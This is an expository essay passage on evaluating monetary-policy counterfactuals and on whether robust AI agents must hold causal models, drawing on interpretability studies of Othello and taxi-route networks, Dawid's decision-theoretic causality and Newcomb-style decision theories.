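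$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of local price changes and $\sigma^2$ the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If the two are equal, the share is one half. If a new policy triples $\sigma^2$, the share falls to a quarter, so a surprise rise in prices has only half its previous effect on output. Effects measured under the old policy would then be wrong under the new one, however many kinds of surprise the economist had studied. The surprises method can therefore handle Lucas's tax credit, but not his example about inflation.

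Linearity also excludes cases where the effect of a surprise depends on the state of the economy or isn't proportional to the surprise's size. McKay and Wolf consider their method suitable for comparing ways of responding to booms and recessions, but less so for policies that change where the economy settles in the long run, such as a new inflation target.

### When the evidence runs out

The remaining difficulty is a lack of data. To imitate any possible rule over 20 quarters, an economist would need 20 kinds of surprise, each with a different effect on the expected path of interest rates. McKay and Wolf had two, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. For each new rule, they chose the combination of the two that came closest to satisfying it. For one disturbance to investment, this worked well for four of the five rules they tried, but not for a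 rule that kept the interest rate fixed.

Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, ask when such approximations are good enough and when a model is needed. Because most of the surprises economists have studied change interest rates only briefly, Caravello and colleagues estimate the effects of short-lived changes from data and use models only for delayed or lasting ones.

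This requires much less than a model of the whole economy. The economist needs a model of how people respond to interest rates, but not of the old policy rule or the disturbances that cause booms and recessions. Caravello and colleagues compare this to predicting how a given change in the quantity demanded affects a price, which requires the slope of the supply curve but not of the demand curve. The economist also needs good forecasts of what would happen under the old policy. In a simulated economy with seven kinds of disturbance, forecasts based on only three variables were nearly good enough to give the right answers, even though three variables are too few to identify all seven disturbances.

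Caravello and colleagues used four models. One has a single representative household, and another has many households with different incomes and uncertain prospects. The other two are versions of these in which price and wage setters give less weight to events further in the future. All four matched the evidence on short-lived interest-rate changes about equally well.

They first asked how American output and inflation would have varied from 1960 to 2019 if the Federal Reserve had followed a rule that gives equal weight to stabilising inflation, stabilising output and avoiding abrupt changes in interest rates. The table shows the volatility of each variable.

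| | Inflation | Output | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 1.98 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| New rule, from data alone | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.84 |
| New rule, one household | 1.67 | 1.80 | 3.75 |
| New rule, many households | 1.63 | 1.77 | 3.50 |
| New rule, one household, less foresight | 1.68 | 1.58 | 3.69 |
| New rule, many households, less foresight | 1.67 | 1.54 | 3.53 |

Every method implies that output could have been much more stable, so in this case the choice of model affects only the size of the improvement. All four models satisfy McKay and Wolf's condition, so the agreement does not test it. The results were similar for the recession that began in 2008. If interest rates had had no lower limit, the rule would have taken them to about −5%. The data alone gave broadly the same results as the models.

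The third case was the rise in inflation in 2021. Forecasts made in the second quarter of that year implied that inflation would stay high for a long time, so the effects of interest rates several years ahead mattered. In the two models with full foresight, the central bank could reduce inflation with little loss of output by promising tighter policy later, and could keep interest rates lower than forecast in the meantime. In the model with one household and less foresight, such promises had little effect on current inflation, so the central bank had to raise interest rates somewhat faster than forecast and accept moderately lower output. The data alone were largely uninformative.

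The models thus gave opposite advice about current interest rates, and the evidence on short-lived changes couldn't settle the disagreement because it contained so little information about foresight. So Caravello and colleagues assumed a level of foresight near the lower end of the range in earlier work. Whether the model had one household or many made almost no difference. A central bank in 2021 could therefore have ignored much of the economy's structure, but it needed to know how far ahead firms look when they set prices.

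## Whether behaving well shows that an agent has a causal model

Caravello and colleagues could compare four models of the economy because someone had written each one down. Nobody can read a doctor's causal model, if she has one, this way. Richens and Everitt instead infer the model from behaviour, and they claim only that a robust agent's policies carry the same information as a causal model. Whether such an agent *has* a causal model depends on what counts as having one and on what makes a model causal.

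### The model and the observer

An outsider who reconstructs a causal graph from an agent's choices first has to choose the variables. One outsider might question a doctor about mosquitoes, infection and fever, and another about rainfall, illness and days off work. If the doctor decides well under interventions on either set, the two outsiders will recover different graphs, each correct for its own variables. It would be odd to conclude that the doctor has a separate causal model for every set of variables an outsider might choose.

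A similar problem arises in expected utility theory. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, an observer can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always appears to maximise expected utility, but this doesn't show that the person calculates anything. *Causality: a decision theoretic approach* (2018) applies the method to causal beliefs, using a decision-maker who chooses between bets on variables that someone may also intervene on. Under one of its axioms, an intervention matters, in effect, only through the value it sets. In the sprinkler example, a bet on wet grass might count only if it rains and the sprinkler happens to be on, or someone might turn the sprinkler on and the bet would count only if it rains. The decision-maker must rank such bets the same way in both cases. As with utilities, choices that satisfy the axiom don't reveal how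 the decision-maker arrives at them.

An agent that follows a lookup table can behave well without explicitly representing the probabilities that its behaviour reveals. Suppose the clinic in Town A handles changes in prevalence with a three-line card: treat nobody below 20%, treat patients with the symptom from 20% to 80%, and treat everybody above 80%. As before, an outsider can work out from the two thresholds how often ill and well patients show the symptom, even though the card lists neither rate.

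The difference matters when the payoffs change. Suppose treating a well patient now costs 3 instead of 1. At prevalence $p$, treating patients with the symptom earns $0.8p - 0.6(1-p)$ and treating everybody earns $p - 3(1-p)$, so the thresholds should move to about 43% and 92%. A clinic that knows how often ill and well patients show the symptom can calculate these thresholds. The clinic with the card can't, even though an outsider could calculate them from the card. Richens and Everitt's suggestion that robustness at one task might explain competence at others therefore requires the further assumption that the agent can use the information in its policies.

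But a table with a separate policy for every shift in their theorem would be enormous. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two. Twenty such variables have $4^{20}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, not counting mixtures. If each variable has at most three direct causes, a causal model of the same environment needs at most 160 probabilities. An agent of realistic size that handles all these shifts must generate its policies from something much smaller than a table. This is a good reason to expect some internal structure, though it need not look like a graph.

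Someone also has to fill in the card. If the clinic's founders used a causal model to calculate its three lines, the model belonged to them, much as the knowledge behind a thermostat belongs to its designers.

### What low regret requires of memory

A theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* goes a little further inside the agent. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, and in each case the right bet wins with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$. An agent whose memory is identical after both histories must bet the same way after both. Its chances of betting wrongly in the two cases therefore add up to 1. If this happens in a share $q$ of the cases tested, the agent's average relative regret is at least

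$$\frac{q}{2} \cdot \frac{4\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$, the minimum regret is 0.075, so an agent with lower regret can't be confusing that many histories.

The theorem limits which histories an agent's memory can merge, but not how the memory encodes them. Nayebi also considers two agents whose regret approaches zero and whose memories contain no unnecessary distinctions. Under suitable tests, their memories must be the same except for their labels. For example, one clinic might store an epidemic as 1 and pollen as 0, and another the reverse. A card and a causal model could both meet this requirement. An agent can also ignore any difference that never affects which bet is right in the tests.

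### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can examine artificial neural networks much more closely than they can examine doctors. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them well, but when the researchers trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fitted its answers even differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

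The same researchers studied networks that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When these networks had to learn new tasks from a few examples, they tended to treat different positions alike if those positions allowed the same next moves. This fits Nayebi's point about untested distinctions, because a network that rereads the whole game before each prediction can predict the next legal moves without distinguishing between such positions.

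An earlier study by Vafa, Chen, Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal. The researchers then forced detours by replacing 1% of the chosen turns with other legal ones. The share of valid routes from a network trained on shortest paths fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds, and a map reconstructed from its routes included streets that don't exist. A network trained on random routes coped much better with detours, possibly because its training covered more of the city.

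These failures don't contradict Richens and Everitt, whose theorem applies only to agents that stay robust. But the failures show that almost perfect performance under familiar conditions is weak evidence of an accurate model. A detour isn't even a mechanism shift, because it leaves the streets unchanged and only puts the taxi somewhere unusual.

The first Othello study, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), had a more encouraging result. Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues trained a network on sequences of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for a probe of a network with random weights. When they edited the activity to represent a different board, the network's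 predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. The edits show that the network uses the board information the probe found. The clinic's card would pass a probe test but not an editing test, because it has no entry for the symptom's mechanism to edit.

In a follow-up the same year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that simple linear probes, which had failed to read whether a square was black or white, worked well for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network used different variables from the ones researchers had first looked for. Observers therefore cannot attribute just any set of variables to an agent if they can test which ones it uses. However, the Othello network represented the current state of the board, not a causal graph of how the variables affect one another.

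### Writing causes as probabilities

Even if researchers found every probability in Richens and Everitt's theorem inside an agent, some statisticians would say that the agent had only a probability model.

Conditioning on seeing the symptom removes all the patients without it from the population, while imposing the symptom removes nobody. Pearl's 1994 paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* relates actions to *imaging*, an operation that the philosopher David Lewis studied. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded state to the states closest to it. In Town A, the closest state to "well without the symptom" is "well with the symptom". In Town B, this can't always be true, because the symptom makes some patients ill. Imaging therefore gives the right answer only if the measure of closeness already reflects the causes.

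Ordinary conditioning also works if the records include another variable, $F$, indicating whether the symptom arose naturally or something imposed it. Suppose each clinic has 1,000 records, half from before something in the water gave everyone the symptom and half from after.

| Ill among patients with the symptom | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom arose naturally | 120 of 190 (63%) | 120 of 190 (63%) |
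| Symptom imposed | 150 of 500 (30%) | 316 of 500 (63%) |
| Both groups together | 270 of 690 (39%) | 436 of 690 (63%) |

In Town A, a clinic that ignores $F$ gets 39%, which is wrong for both periods. A clinic that conditions on $F$ gets the right figures without any notation for interventions. The causal direction now determines when the disease is independent of $F$. In Town B, the two are independent once we know the symptom, whereas in Town A they are independent only if we don't condition on it.

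Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, builds causal inference on variables like $F$, which he calls regime indicators. For a treatment $T$ with two values, the indicator has three: someone imposes the treatment, someone withholds it, or the choice is left to circumstances. The indicator has no probability distribution, since it labels the situation instead of describing a chance event. The simplest causal assumption is

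$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp F_T \mid T$$

This means that the distribution of the outcome $Y$ for a given treatment is the same whether the treatment was imposed or arose naturally. In Dawid's account, such independences are a graph's entire causal content. In one of his examples, an arrow runs from $Z$ to $X$, but the two variables may merely share a common cause. The graph implies nothing about the effect of intervening on $Z$ because it has no regime indicator for $Z$.

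Dawid's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* represents the decision to intervene as a variable, which is "idle" when no one intervenes and has a "set" option for each value that someone could impose. The idea is older than the paper. Dawid credits Pearl with pioneering explicit intervention variables in 1993 and wonders why Pearl soon largely abandoned them.

### Where the causal assumptions go

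Before the water changed, $F$ had the same value in every record, so adding it would not have helped either clinic tell which town it was in. The clinics would have had to assume one of the independences. Dawid accepts this, and much of his paper is about when such assumptions are justified. For example, people who choose to take aspirin may have worse headaches than those who don't. Dawid therefore distinguishes the treatment a person intends to take from the treatment they receive. If the intention provides no further information about the outcome once we know the treatment received, we can apply the old data directly.

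*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) makes a similar case using aspirin. The paper uses one joint probability model for two worlds, one in which people choose their dose and one in which someone assigns it. The worlds share the mechanisms that determine how severe headaches are and how long they last, but not the mechanism that determines the dose. In one of the paper's simulated settings, doubling the assigned dose halves the average length of a headache. Among people who choose their own dose, those who take twice as much have headaches that last about 55% longer, because their headaches were more severe before they took it. Conditioning in the joint model correctly gives both the effect of assigning a dose and the pattern among people who choose their own.

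Mlodozeniec and colleagues trace much of the dispute to the word "statistical". Pearl has said that causal questions can't be answered in statistical vocabulary, while the statistician Andrew Gelman has complained that Pearl complicates statistical problems with causal structure. If "statistical" refers only to associations among the observed variables, Pearl is right. If it includes a joint model of both worlds, it covers causal inference too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues would keep the do-notation as a useful shorthand for the second world, though it requires care with the direction of arrows, as the example of the two towns shows.

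Herrmann, Mohseni and colleagues defend a philosophical version of this view in *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation* (2026), which Nayebi describes as an attempt to reduce reasoning about interventions to probabilistic reasoning over more variables. In the abstract of his talk *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) disputes that the causal hierarchy theorem makes causal claims irreducible to probability, and proposes a representation theorem modelled on Bruno de Finetti's. De Finetti showed that anyone who thinks the order of an endless series of coin tosses is irrelevant must assign probabilities as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads. A causal version would presumably derive causal beliefs from similar patterns in a person's probabilities.

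The causal hierarchy theorem and a reduction of this kind can both be correct. The theorem concerns what follows from observational probabilities, which are the same in the two towns. The reduction starts with probabilities for both values of $F$. Ibeling and Icard's *Probabilistic Reasoning Across the Causal Hierarchy* shows that a formal language for interventions is strictly more expressive than one for ordinary probability. Adding $F$ as a new variable doesn't refute this result either, because it changes what the probabilities are about.

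Interventionists reply that the independences across regimes *are* the causal claims. In James Woodward's theory, roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) repeats his example of a barometer. A storm makes the barometer's needle fall, but forcing the needle down doesn't bring a storm. On this view, saying that storms are independent of whether someone forces the needle is the same as saying that the needle doesn't cause storms.

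The decision to intervene also has to be unrelated to other causes of storms, and this is itself a causal condition. Suppose instead that a sailor forces the needle down only when he sees dark clouds. Storms will then be more common when someone has forced the needle, although the needle has no effect on them. Dawid, who considers his view close to Woodward's, takes external manipulation as an undefined starting point. His regime variables therefore make causal assumptions explicit, but they don't explain manipulation in non-causal terms.

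*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines the related danger that a causal model can become impossible to refute. Suppose a clinic in Town A believes that the symptom causes the disease, and then finds that only 30% of patients are ill after the water gives everyone the symptom. The clinic could insist that the water also changed the disease's mechanism, and so was not an intervention on the symptom alone. If an action counts as an intervention only when the model predicts its effects correctly, no result can refute the model. To make the model testable, the clinic has to specify beforehand which actions count as interventions.

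In a 2022 exchange, Pearl and Dawid disagreed less about substance than their different terminology suggests. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) finds Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with causal graphs. Dawid responds that Pearl misunderstands his proposals because Pearl is attached to graphs without regime variables. They do differ in that Dawid avoids counterfactual quantities altogether, as Shpitser (2022) points out in a comment on Dawid's paper. This difference doesn't affect Richens and Everitt's theorem, which involves interventions but not counterfactuals.

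Whether we describe an agent's knowledge in causal or probabilistic terms matters little to this debate, because an agent with the right probabilities for every regime can work out the effects of every intervention. An agent that copes with every shift by using only probabilities therefore has causal knowledge in another form, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that robust agents need such knowledge.

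### Newcomb's problem

An agent can have a causal model without judging its own actions by their effects. Dawid doubts that decisions like the clinic's are about causation. In his example, taking an umbrella affects whether he gets wet but not whether it rains, and he finds it arguable whether a problem is causal when the action changes only the loss. Unmediated decisions are problems of this kind, so the causal content of Richens and Everitt's theorem comes from the shifts rather than from the effects of the agent's action.

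According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. According to *evidential decision theory*, it should choose the action that would be the best news. The two theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a 99% success rate has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

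*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also considers *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses how it would like every instance of its decision procedure to behave. The paper compares the theories on two further problems. In one, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million if and only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. In the other, you play a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with the same source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the table, $D$ is the decision, $o$ the observations and $\tilde D$ the policy.

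| Theory | Chooses the highest | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D = d, o]$ | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D = d), o]$ | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D = \tilde d)]$ | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In a mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the mechanism of the prediction. Conditional on taking one box, the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, because the decision is evidence about the policy and therefore about the prediction. An intervention on the decision cuts its link to the policy, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. An intervention on the policy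 changes both the decision and the prediction, so taking one box is optimal under functional decision theory.

In the clinic, no other mechanism depends on the clinic's policy and the three theories agree, so Richens and Everitt's theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. In Newcomb's problem, even the meaning of low regret is disputed. If regret compares whole policies and the prediction depends on the policy, taking both boxes has a regret of $979,000. A causal decision theorist would hold the contents of the boxes fixed, so taking one box would have a regret of $1,000 and taking both would have none.

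Evidential and causal agents also need different knowledge. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an evidential agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents choose. A causal agent needs to know the results of interventions, for example from an experiment that randomizes choices in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. But this comparison assumes that the predictor is fixed. Suppose its accuracy can change, and the agent learns only which mechanism someone has replaced. An evidential agent should switch to taking both boxes when the accuracy falls below 50.05%, so it has to know how the replacement affects the predictor. It may need a causal model of its environment for that, even though it still treats its own action as evidence. A causal agent takes both boxes whatever the accuracy, so an outsider could learn nothing about the predictor from the agent's choices.

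The twin case complicates what counts as an agent's causal model. Intervening on your policy could mean changing the compiled program in one machine, which leaves your twin's behaviour the same, or changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which changes your twin's behaviour too. MacDermott and colleagues call these the physical and logical notions of causality, and functional decision theory uses the logical one. They add that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas others can copy or inspect an AI system's code. For such systems, the claim that the agent has a causal model is incomplete unless it specifies which interventions the model covers.

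### Tests and arguments that would settle these questions

To find out whether a robust agent uses a causal model, researchers could edit one mechanism inside it, as the Othello researchers edited the board. Suppose they trained a network to handle changes in the clinic's prevalence and found where it represents the share of well patients who show the symptom. If they then changed that share from 20% to 40%, a network that calculates its policies from the mechanism should start treating patients with the symptom at a prevalence of 33% instead of 20%, and everybody at 75% instead of 80%. It should also adjust correctly to new payoffs. If no single edit moved both thresholds this way, the network would be more like the card, but researchers would have to try several sets of variables before concluding that.

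No experiment of this kind can settle whether causation reduces to probability, because both sides predict the same results. The reduction would succeed if its supporters could state, without causal terms, what distinguishes a regime variable from any other variable that satisfies the same independences. A theorem like de Finetti's would help only if its conditions captured this distinction without causal terms.

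Researchers could use two tests to find out which decision theory an agent follows and whether it can tell an imposed choice from its own. They could vary the accuracy of a predictor that reads the agent's policy, and see whether the agent's choice changes at 50.05%. They could also tell the agent that a random device will choose for it, and ask what it expects to find in the box. Researchers can't determine from the agent's behaviour or causal model which theory it *ought* to follow, because that depends on whether a decision-maker's options are single actions or whole policies.
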